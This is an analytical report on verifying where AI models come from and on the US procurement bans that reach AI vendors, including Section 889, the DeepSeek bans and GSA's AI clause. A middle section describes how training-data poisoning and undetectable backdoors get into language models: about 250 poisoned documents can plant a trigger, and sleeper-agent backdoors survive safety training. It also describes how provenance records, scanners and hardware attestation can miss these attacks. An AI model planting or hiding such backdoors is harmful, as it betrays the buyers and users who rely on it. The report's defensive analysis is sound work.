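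The scanners miss some attacks and flag some harmless models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 697 harmless models, and another scanner flagged nearly every model. All three scanners in the comparison failed to scan seven example attacks because they couldn't find instructions that ordinary AI software would find and run. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows the same loading path as the AI software and uses a language model to judge the instructions' purpose. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The researchers already knew about most of the attacks in the benchmark when they built the scanner, so it might miss new ones.

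A simpler option for the example vendor is to refuse all Pickle files. CoSAI mentions such a ban as something a company could enforce automatically.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature on a finished model doesn't show what happened before the signing. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that grew out of Google's internal controls, has producers create a provenance record during the build. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

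| Level | What the producer provides | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Against honest mistakes |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A record from a hardened service that separates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | Against tampering during the build |

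In the SolarWinds attack, the SUNSPOT malware swapped a source file while the build was running, so a level 2 service could have signed a record listing the clean source code. Level 3 makes that kind of interference much harder, but a buyer still has to trust the build service, because an attacker who controls it can make it sign a false record.

SLSA covers a single build. A related framework, in-toto, collects signed statements from every step, such as cleaning the data, training and fine-tuning. *Atlas* (2025), a paper from Intel Labs, explains that a buyer can then set a policy on who may carry out each step and in what order, and check the statements against it. The example vendor could produce these statements for its own fine-tuning, but could supply them for the base model's training only if the original developer had made them at the time.

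In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Google describes adopting signed records that connect a model to the account that trained it, so that an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed. But it found the higher SLSA levels hard to reach for models. Training takes a long time, uses specialized hardware that is difficult to isolate, and often involves improvised steps that nobody records centrally. Engineers can also add new data or code during a run. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept from the Sigstore project, generates provenance for a small image model and lists training on GPUs, the chips used for almost all large models, as future work.

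### Why rebuilding a model doesn't settle it

For ordinary software, a buyer can avoid trusting the producer's records by repeating the build. If two independent builds give identical files, an attacker would have had to tamper with both. Volunteers have made such matching builds possible for more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used free operating system, according to the project's continuous tests.

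Repeating a leading model's training to check its origin would cost about as much as training it the first time. The checker would also need the training data, which developers often keep secret and sometimes have no right to share. Even with the data and the money, the checker would probably get a slightly different file.

The difference comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the answer. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. A GPU splits a sum among thousands of small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times and builds each step on the last, so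 tiny differences can grow.

Even quantization, a much simpler step, is hard to check at present. It shrinks a finished model by storing each weight less precisely. Many people run models quantized by someone other than the developer, so the developer's signature no longer matches the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the build for an outsider to repeat it under controlled conditions. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the software version and build settings.

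Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories anyway. They reproduced one using only what the publisher had disclosed. After working out two undisclosed details, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a standard PC-type processor. The details were the precision used for each part of the model and whether the build software merged a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning merging off produced identical files on the machines they tested for this and changed a standard measure of model quality by only 0.06%. Publishers could adopt this fix now, but it wouldn't help if the original weights were malicious, because an exact rebuild would reproduce the malicious model.

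Rebuilding might be realistic for the example vendor's fine-tuning, which is much smaller than the original training. An agency that was worried enough could pay an assessor to repeat the fine-tuning with the vendor's data, though the assessor would need to decide in advance how large a difference between the two models to accept.

### Proofs, secure hardware and lineage tests

Researchers have tried to verify training without repeating the whole run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues have the trainer save copies of the model at intervals and record the order of the training data. A checker then reruns a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. The checker has to allow for small differences caused by rounding, and later researchers used that allowance to fake convincing records without doing the training.

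Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the allowance for hardware nondeterminism. The trainer calculates at higher precision than it needs and logs its rounding decisions, which the checker follows. This gave identical results on three types of GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters. But the checker still has to see the data and redo the training, so cost and secrecy remain problems.

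A zero-knowledge proof solves the secrecy problem by letting someone prove that they did a computation correctly without revealing the private data they used. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues could check a proof in a fraction of a second, but generating it took 15 minutes for each training step on a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and a modest language model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times larger than the model they tested. Faster methods will probably appear, but they will need to be much faster to be practical for language models.

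Secure hardware is much closer to practical use. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program they loaded. *Atlas* combines this hardware with public logs to record a model's path from training to use. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. They measured queries on one GPU, so the figure may not apply to training a large model, which requires constantly moving data between many GPUs.

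The buyer also has to trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed how to extract the secret keys that such hardware uses to sign its statements, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, so an agency would have to consider who can enter the cloud provider's data center.

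Hardware attestation could still let the agency check which model the vendor's server has loaded, which a signed file can't do. Before sending a question, the agency's software could request a signed statement identifying the loaded model and compare its hash with the one in the contract. A more ambitious system would sign every answer. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, writes that no production system yet signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a specific model and its training data.

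Lineage tests instead look for similarities between two models' weights. Models that started training from different random numbers have unrelated weights, even if they were trained on the same data, while a fine-tuned model stays recognizably close to its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, without training data or the developers' cooperation. An assessor with access to the example vendor's weights could use a test like this to confirm which base model the vendor had used, or to catch a vendor hiding a foreign one. The assessor would also need a copy of the suspected parent, and the test wouldn't show whether that parent was safe.

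### A true record of a poisoned model

A model could contain a backdoor even if the original developer signed the files, produced level 3 provenance, used secure hardware and listed every dataset. An attacker might have tampered with the training data before the developer collected it.

An attacker may need very little poisoned training data to tamper with a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

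Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of documents, larger models may be easier to poison, since their developers collect more data from more places.

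Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer. The largest leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. And an attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset and past the developer's filters, which may be the hardest part. But provenance offers little protection against this kind of attack, because even a perfect record would list the dataset with its correct hash, and the 250 documents would be inside it.

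Testing the finished model may not reveal the backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that a buyer who can only query it has no feasible way to find an input on which it behaves differently from the original. The trainer can find such inputs easily with a secret key. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption.

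The other result covers buyers who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple types of model. The malicious trainer runs the normal training program on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. A record of the code, data and machines would therefore be accurate but wouldn't reveal the tampering. The record would prevent this attack if it also fixed the random numbers and they came from a source the trainer didn't control. The proof rules out a general guarantee that careful inspection will find backdoors, but it doesn't show that today's language models can contain backdoors this well hidden from someone with the weights.

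In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove them. Microsoft researchers had more success in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), with a scanner that searches a model for traces of the poisoned examples it has memorized. The scanner needs the model's weights, so the example vendor could use it on the base model but the agency couldn't. A clean result also doesn't rule out other kinds of backdoor. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes automatic checks of signed claims before a company releases a model, acknowledges that subtle backdoors may require separate tests designed to detect them.

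Provenance becomes more useful once a problem is discovered. If someone found a backdoor in a base model, a vendor with good records could identify its affected products within minutes. Few outsiders could do the same now. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced vulnerable models into other models, software packages and finished applications, and found that existing metadata connects them only partly. The researchers had to combine several data sources to follow a model's path. They propose machine-readable vulnerability records for models, like those for ordinary software, so that a warning about a base model could reach everyone who had built on it.

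## When does Section 889 catch an AI vendor?

A vendor could lose its federal contracts under Section 889 because of a router in an office that does no federal work, even if it can prove exactly where its model came from.

### The two bans

Part A of Section 889 bars agencies from buying anything that relies on restricted equipment, which the law calls "covered equipment." Part B bars them from contracting with companies that use covered equipment, either directly or through another product or service. Both parts apply to even very small purchases. The law, reproduced in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, also bars agencies from spending loan and grant money on covered equipment.

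Whether something is covered depends on who made it and, for three of the five named companies, on its purpose:

| Company | What is covered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, ZTE | Telecommunications equipment | None |
| Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua | Video surveillance and telecommunications equipment | It serves public safety, the security of government facilities, physical surveillance of critical infrastructure, or another national security purpose |
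| Any company | Telecommunications or video surveillance services | One of the five provides the service, or the service uses their covered equipment |
| Others that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes are tied to the Chinese government | Telecommunications or video surveillance equipment and services | The Secretary first consults the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI director |

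A Huawei router is covered wherever it is used, but a Hikvision camera is covered only if it serves one of the listed purposes. The same rules apply to equipment from the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates.

The equipment must also be a "substantial or essential component" of some system, or "critical technology" within one. The contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, defines a substantial or essential component as any component necessary for the proper function or performance of equipment, a system or a service. This definition is broad, and a cheap switch that connects an office to the internet would probably meet it. Critical technology currently means items on certain export-control, weapons and nuclear lists. Section 889 catches an export-controlled chip only if the chip is also covered equipment.

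Section 889 has two exceptions. The first is for telecommunications equipment that can't route or redirect users' data or make it visible. The second is for services that connect to someone else's facilities, such as roaming on a foreign mobile network or backhaul (the links between a local network and the core of a telephone or internet system). In the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020), the council that writes the purchasing rules reads the second exception narrowly, applying it to services an agency buys but not to services a contractor uses itself.

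The head of an agency could once waive either ban for a company that needed more time. The company had to justify the delay, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain, and submit a plan for phasing it out. The council expected each waiver to take at least a few weeks and noted that an agency in a hurry could choose another supplier. These waivers had to end by August 13, 2022, so only the Director of National Intelligence can grant one now. O'Mara (2020) mentions a last-minute Defense Department waiver that moved Part B's starting date from August 13 to September 30, 2020.

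### What a contractor has to do

The Federal Register (2026) sets out the statements and reports that the codified rules require. With the search and the subcontracting duty added, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The company checks SAM, the government's registry of contractors, for suppliers excluded because of covered equipment.
2. It makes a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses any.
3. It states in the registry whether it provides covered equipment to the government and whether it uses any.
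4. If it answers yes to either question, it answers again with each offer. If the answer is still yes, it gives details such as the maker, the model number and the planned use.
5. If it discovers covered equipment during a contract, it reports this within one business day. Within another 10 business days it describes what it did to prevent the problem and what it will do in future.
6. It includes the clause in its subcontracts, but leaves out Part B.

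A reasonable inquiry is a search for information the company already has about who made its equipment, and it doesn't have to include an audit. An invoice in the example vendor's overseas office would count as information the vendor has, even if nobody at headquarters has seen it. If the landlord bought the cameras and the vendor has no record of them, the vendor could probably answer "does not" in good faith even if Section 889 covers those cameras.

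Oddly, the inquiry standard applies only to a contractor's statement about its own use of covered equipment. Cassidy, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* that a contractor currently has no duty to make a reasonable inquiry before stating that it won't provide such equipment to the government. The search requirement is therefore less clearly defined for the product an agency buys than for the contractor's own office.

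### The rewrite of Part 40

On June 23, 2026, the council proposed to move Section 889 into Part 40 of the purchasing rules, alongside bans on Kaspersky software, TikTok, certain foreign drones, and products named in FASCSA orders. It took comments until July 23. The proposal would apply one inquiry standard and one reporting period to all of these bans, and change several details of Section 889:

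| Subject | Codified rules | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Search before promising not to provide covered equipment | No stated standard | Reasonable inquiry |
| How a company states that it complies | Answers in the registry | Submitting an offer, unless it discloses a problem |
| Deadline for reporting a discovery | One business day | 72 hours |
| "Produced" | Undefined | Manufactured, designed, developed, or licensed the intellectual property |
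| "Critical technology" | Items on control lists | Technology a system can't adequately work without |
| "Telecommunications equipment" | Undefined | Defined |
| "Use" | Undefined | Leaves out commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services and employees' personal equipment |

The longer deadline makes less difference than it seems. For example, a company that finds a Huawei router on a Friday afternoon has until Monday under either version. The new way of making the statement could matter more, because a company would promise compliance by submitting an offer, even if it had never read the relevant clause. The new inquiry standard would also cover only "accessible" information. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) notes that contractors wouldn't have to gather information from outside the company.

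Some agencies already use an interim version of Part 40. The Defense Department, whose newer name is the Department of War, adopted one on February 1, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*. A July revision keeps the instruction to use it (Department of War, 2026). DHS has its own interim text, in which one provision replaces five older ones. The example vendor therefore has to check which version its agency uses. However, *Part 40—Information Security and Supply Chain Security* (2025), a marked-up copy, shows that the interim text leaves the definition of covered equipment unchanged.

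### Four ordinary cases

Suppose the vendor's overseas office uses Hikvision cameras. The vendor can argue that guarding an ordinary office isn't one of the listed purposes, which seems right for a sales office. The argument is weaker if the office's staff can log in to the machines that hold the agency's data, because an agency might call protecting that access a national security purpose. The text doesn't settle the point. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell and install security equipment, told the council that clearer definitions were the most pressing need in the final rule.

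It is also unclear whether the vendor "uses" cameras that belong to its landlord. The council's 2020 rule doesn't define "use" (Security Industry Association, *SIA Analysis of New Government Rules on Select Chinese Video Surveillance*, 2020). But when the council asked for comments, it gave landlords as an example of someone who might provide equipment that a contractor uses under the law. A cautious vendor would assume the landlord's cameras count.

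The office's legal form may matter more than the lease. Part B applies to the entity that signs the contract. An overseas branch is part of that entity, so Part B covers the equipment it uses. Part B probably doesn't cover equipment used only by a separate subsidiary. In 2020 the council considered extending Part B to a contractor's domestic affiliates, parents and subsidiaries, but the clause in force in March 2026 does not include them.

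The easiest case is networking gear in a rented data center. If the agency's questions reach the model through a Huawei switch, the service can't work without that switch, so Part A bars the agency from buying the service, even though the cloud provider owns the switch. Part B would also catch the vendor for using the provider's service. The exception for equipment that can't route data wouldn't help, because a switch directs traffic.

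Finding out about the switch is harder because the vendor can see its virtual machines but not the racks. A reasonable inquiry doesn't require the vendor to ask. The clause requires the vendor to pass Part A down to subcontractors, including those selling commercial services, but a small customer may have trouble getting a large cloud provider to accept an extra clause.

If a vendor's overseas office buys internet service from a local carrier with Huawei equipment in its network, Part B may bar the vendor from federal contracts, because the council reads the exception for third-party connections as not protecting the vendor's own use. A company phone roaming on a ZTE network raises the same problem, although the 2026 proposal would exempt an employee's personal phone.

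The council seems to have recognized that this was awkward. It asked companies what they would do in countries where covered equipment is common and alternatives may not exist, and it listed relocating a building as an example of a possible cost. In practice, the vendor probably has no record of its carrier's equipment, so it could make a reasonable inquiry, find nothing and truthfully report that.

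Part B doesn't flow down to subcontractors, so a small firm that the vendor hires to write fine-tuning examples can keep a ZTE router for its own business. Part A would apply if the firm ran part of the service sold to the agency through that router.

The vendor's own position is less certain because the text supports two readings. Part B covers a company that uses any service that uses covered equipment as an essential component. Read literally, that includes the writing service if the firm delivers its work through the router. The 2020 rule describes the vendor's task more narrowly, as checking whether it uses a supplier's covered equipment. The narrower reading is more workable, because under the literal one a contractor would have to check the router at its accountant's office.

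### Chips, clouds and weights

Huawei also makes AI chips, which do the arithmetic for training and running models. For Huawei, the definition covers only telecommunications equipment, a term the current clause doesn't define. AI chips don't fit the term's ordinary meaning well. The interim Part 40 text lists information technology, such as computers, separately from telecommunications equipment when it defines what FASCSA orders can cover. That definition belongs to another law, but it suggests that the two terms aren't interchangeable.

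A chip alone is therefore probably outside Section 889. But training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data. If Huawei also supplied the switches connecting them, those switches are much more likely to be telecommunications equipment, and the cluster couldn't work without them. A vendor that bought a complete Huawei cluster would probably fall under Part B even if none of the chips counted as telecommunications equipment. The proposed definition of that term might settle whether the chips count. A separate ban on chips from certain Chinese makers is due to begin in December 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026), but Huawei isn't one of the companies it currently names.

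A cloud service needs a network, and Huawei's cloud presumably uses Huawei's own network equipment. A vendor that rents machines there would therefore be using a service with covered equipment as an essential component, whether or not renting computing power counts as a telecommunications service. Part B would apply even if the vendor used the account only for commercial customers in Asia. If the agency's own service ran there, Part A would apply too.

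Section 889 probably doesn't apply to a vendor just because its model was trained on Huawei hardware. Suppose the example vendor's base model came from a developer that trained it on a Huawei cluster, and the vendor now runs it on American machines with no covered equipment. Both bans depend on what a product or company "uses", in the present tense. A finished weights file doesn't use the machines that produced it, and the developer has no contract with the agency.

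The same reasoning probably holds if Huawei trained the model itself. A model is software that predicts text, which would be hard to classify as telecommunications equipment. The 2026 proposal's broader definition of "produced" wouldn't change this, since it only concerns who made a piece of covered equipment. An agency worried about Chinese models would have to rely on other bans or its own contract terms.

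The result changes if the vendor does its own fine-tuning on rented Huawei machines, because it is then using the equipment. Once it has moved to another provider, it can truthfully answer "does not" and keep selling the model it fine-tuned on the Huawei machines.

### What the bans cost

The council estimated in 2020 that Part B would cost contractors at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year figure came from the assumption that companies would spend three hours on a separate statement for each of roughly 38.9 million contract awards. The council estimated that reviewing those statements would cost the government another $11 billion, because it assumed that reading one would take as long as writing it.

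That estimate soon became outdated. From October 26, 2020, under the last of the rules listed in *Section 889 Policies*, companies that answered "does not" in the registry could skip the separate statements. In May 2026 the council put the burden at 1,844,850 hours a year for 987,978 companies, or just under two hours each. At the 2020 hourly rate, that is about $175 million. According to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), the proposed Part 40 would reduce the total to 213,987 hours and 19,894 respondents, even though the new total covers more rules. Most companies would presumably no longer be counted because they would have nothing to disclose.

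These figures may leave out the larger costs. In 2020 the council had no reliable data on companies' costs of searching for covered equipment and couldn't estimate the cost of removing it. It also expected some firms to leave the federal market, particularly in innovative fields such as digital services, so agencies would have fewer suppliers and pay higher prices. A young AI company with few federal sales might reasonably decide that those sales don't justify tracing every router abroad.

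There is little evidence about removal, and the paperwork estimates don't show how many contractors have replaced equipment. The council cited a trade group's estimate that the law would affect at least a quarter of the group's rural wireless carriers, and Congress told agencies with grant programs to help such businesses replace their equipment. *116th Congress Public Law 124* later made Section 889's definition one basis for the Federal Communications Commission's list of restricted equipment.

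Enforcement depends largely on contractors' own statements. A company that makes an inaccurate statement breaches its contract and can lose it, and the American Bar Association's *Mind Your Due Diligence* warns of fraud claims as well. The paper also objects that companies of different sizes can't apply the rule consistently, because a large contractor may have a complete equipment inventory and therefore more to find and disclose than a small one with poor records.

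### Does it make anyone safer?

The argument for the bans is strongest for equipment that carries data. Whoever controls a router's software may be able to copy or redirect the traffic that passes through it. In its 2020 rule, the council argued that Chinese companies, including the five named ones, have a legal duty to cooperate with their country's intelligence services. Excluding the maker removes this risk, which a clean inspection can't do because the maker could add something harmful in a later update. A brand is also much easier to check than the quality of someone's code.

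Part B also makes more sense for AI vendors than for many other contractors. The example vendor's weights and the agency's questions are on machines the agency doesn't own, so a ban limited to the agency's own equipment wouldn't protect them. A compromised router in the vendor's office could help an intruder reach them even if the office did no federal work.

Section 889's list of brands covers only a small part of what an intelligence service can do. Russian attackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds, an American company, and Section 889 would not have affected the purchase. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in a permitted router or steal an employee's password. Section 889 defines "covered foreign country" as China alone, although a separate Defense Department ban for nuclear and homeland defense missions can also cover companies tied to Russia.

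Section 889 can miss even the named companies' technology. JD Supra's *The List of Forbidden Products Grows* notes that the law doesn't address American manufacturers' products that contain those companies' parts. The proposed definition of "produced" would help with products that Huawei designed or licensed but sold under another name, but it would do less about a Huawei part inside an otherwise American device.

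The bans also cover AI risks unevenly. They may disqualify the example vendor for using a foreign carrier whose routers handle mostly encrypted traffic, while allowing a base model trained entirely on a Huawei cluster, where someone could have altered the weights. Nobody appears to have measured how much espionage Section 889 has prevented, and the council's 2020 analysis describes the benefits but doesn't quantify them. Keeping these companies' routers out of contractors' networks plausibly closes a route for spying, but applying the same rule to every connection a contractor uses abroad is harder to justify.

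The inquiry is probably the weakest part, because a company that looks harder than required may find something it must report. An agency could partly fix this by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to inspect the equipment at each site with access to the model. For the example vendor's overseas office, that might mean asking someone to read the labels on the cameras and the router.

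## Which other bans reach AI models, chips and suppliers?

Section 889 restricts equipment, so it would probably let the example vendor sell a model that Huawei had trained. Four other rules apply more directly to AI.

| Rule | What it names | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | AI from DeepSeek and companies tied to its funder | The Defense Department and its contractors | Law since December 2025 |
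| Section 5949 | Chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | Agencies and their suppliers | Begins in December 2027 |
| FASCSA orders | Any supplier or product listed in an order, including DeepSeek | The agencies an order covers, and their contractors | In force |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | No company; it sets conditions for language models that handle government data | Companies selling AI under GSA contracts | In effect since October 19, 2026 |

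### The Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of popular open-weight models, or from High Flyer, the Chinese investment fund that backs it. Contractors can't use the banned AI either, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* says the ban also covers "successor AI" and technology that High Flyer supported or indirectly owns 20% of. Contractors would have trouble tracing that indirect ownership.

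The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6604 of the act separately requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

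Published summaries differ on which AI Section 1532 bans. The Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale describe a general ban on AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a ban on DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, High Flyer, plus an instruction to the Secretary to consider guidance restricting the wider group. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, supports Kraus's account. It lists separate definitions for "covered artificial intelligence", meaning AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, and "covered artificial intelligence companies", which include companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence.

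The narrower reading is probably right, though a second editor hasn't yet checked AGORA's summary. Under that reading, Section 1532 alone doesn't stop a defense contractor from using Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation* has separately barred most new defense contracts with listed Chinese military companies, or companies they control, since June 30, 2026. It restricts who can hold the contract and exempts components, so it probably doesn't stop an American vendor from building on such a company's model.

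### Chips from three Chinese makers

Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 names three chipmakers: SMIC (chips designed by other companies), CXMT (memory chips) and YMTC (storage chips). From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include these companies' chips. The law allows waivers and doesn't require anyone to remove chips already installed. Contractors' exact duties depend on contract terms that the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council proposed in 2026.

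This ban may cover some AI hardware that Section 889 misses. It doesn't list Huawei, but SMIC reportedly makes Huawei's AI chips, so a server that uses them would contain SMIC products. For the example vendor, a more likely problem is a CXMT memory chip in a rented server, though it's unclear whether a model sold through an API "includes" the chips it runs on.

As with Section 889, a model trained on restricted hardware and then moved to permitted machines would probably pass.

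### Orders against a named supplier

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, lets the government exclude a supplier without waiting for Congress to name it. A council of agencies reviews the evidence and recommends an order, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue it for civilian agencies.

DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the signed order to July 24, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to June 26. The order took effect on issuance, but no notice appeared in the Federal Register until October 20. A vendor that relied on the Federal Register would have learned about the ban about three months late, or nearly four if the June date is correct.

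Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, except on national security systems and systems that hold certain compartmented intelligence. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it applies to American vendors too. That phrase seems to clearly cover a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. It's less clear whether it covers a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or one that only uses a method from DeepSeek's published research.

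Mullin's main reasons concern data. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it, and an employee's prompts could reveal sensitive information. These are good reasons to ban DeepSeek's own app and API, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on American machines, because the prompts never reach DeepSeek. The reason to ban such a copy is that someone may have hidden something harmful in it. Mullin also raised this risk, and a buyer can't easily rule it out.

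An agency that wants an exception has to apply 60 days in advance and give a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a critical task without the product. Mullin encouraged agencies to log more activity and watch for unusual traffic until they finish removing DeepSeek.

Contractors have to look for these orders themselves. The codified purchasing rules require them to check SAM, the contractor registry, at least every three months and to report a banned product within three business days of finding it.

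### GSA's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) instead wrote conditions for any language model that handles government data. It issued a first draft on March 6, 2026, revised it in June, and released the final text at the end of September.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractor must reduce the risks of foreign control | Still has terms on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open AI |
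| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Terms flow down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed only "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States. It would have banned any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled, which would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones. Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors would also have had to list every AI system they used. After a security incident, they would have had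 to send daily updates until they had resolved it.

Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that companies objected strongly to the ban on foreign components, which extended to open-source data and research. The objection seems fair. AI developers everywhere use the same public datasets and software packages, so a strict reading might have left agencies with nothing to buy.

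GSA's June draft replaced the ban with a duty to reduce the risks of foreign control, but it reached further along the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's terms had to flow down even to companies that might not be party to the main contract. The example vendor couldn't have imposed these terms on the original developer of its base model, because it has no way to negotiate with that developer.

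Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, which publishes open models and so had an interest in the outcome. His principle works well for protecting the agency's prompts, since only companies that handle them can leak them, but it works badly for tampering, because a developer can plant a backdoor without handling the agency's data.

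GSA largely adopted the principle anyway. The final clause covers AI the government is buying and generally leaves out tools a contractor uses only internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing policy that doesn't need formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

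A contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and be able to document this, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also has seven days to tell the government about a change that substantially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

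Under the clause, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or for fully open models, which come with their architecture, weights, code and training data. Open-weight models, which come without the training code and data, don't get this exception. The distinction has some logic, since an outsider can at least search published training data for poisoned examples. But few leading models are fully open, so the exception probably helps very few vendors.

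### An American product with a Chinese base model

Suppose the open-weight model that the example vendor fine-tuned came from China. Which rules apply depends heavily on whether DeepSeek made it.

| Rule | DeepSeek's model | Another Chinese developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| FASCSA order (civilian agencies) | Banned unless the agency gets an exception | Not named in the DeepSeek order |
| Section 1532 (Defense Department) | Banned without a waiver | Probably allowed unless the Department restricts it |
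| GSA clause | Foreign-control terms apply | Foreign-control terms apply |
| Section 5949 | Covers chips in the product, not the model's origin | Same |
| Section 889 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

If the vendor builds on DeepSeek, it can't sell its service to the civilian agency without an exception, even though the model runs in the United States and the vendor has retrained it. No ban by name would block the same service built on Qwen. Johnson notes that officials have also worried about models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but the order names only DeepSeek. If the danger is that Chinese law could force a developer to tamper with a model, it's hard to see why the order should shut out only one Chinese company's weights.

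The GSA clause might fill part of this gap if the agency buys through GSA. Its flow-down terms apply to subcontractors, and the original developer doesn't meet the clause's definition of one because it never handles government data. But GSA made no exception for open-weight models, so the vendor should probably assume that it has to deal with the foreign-control terms itself.

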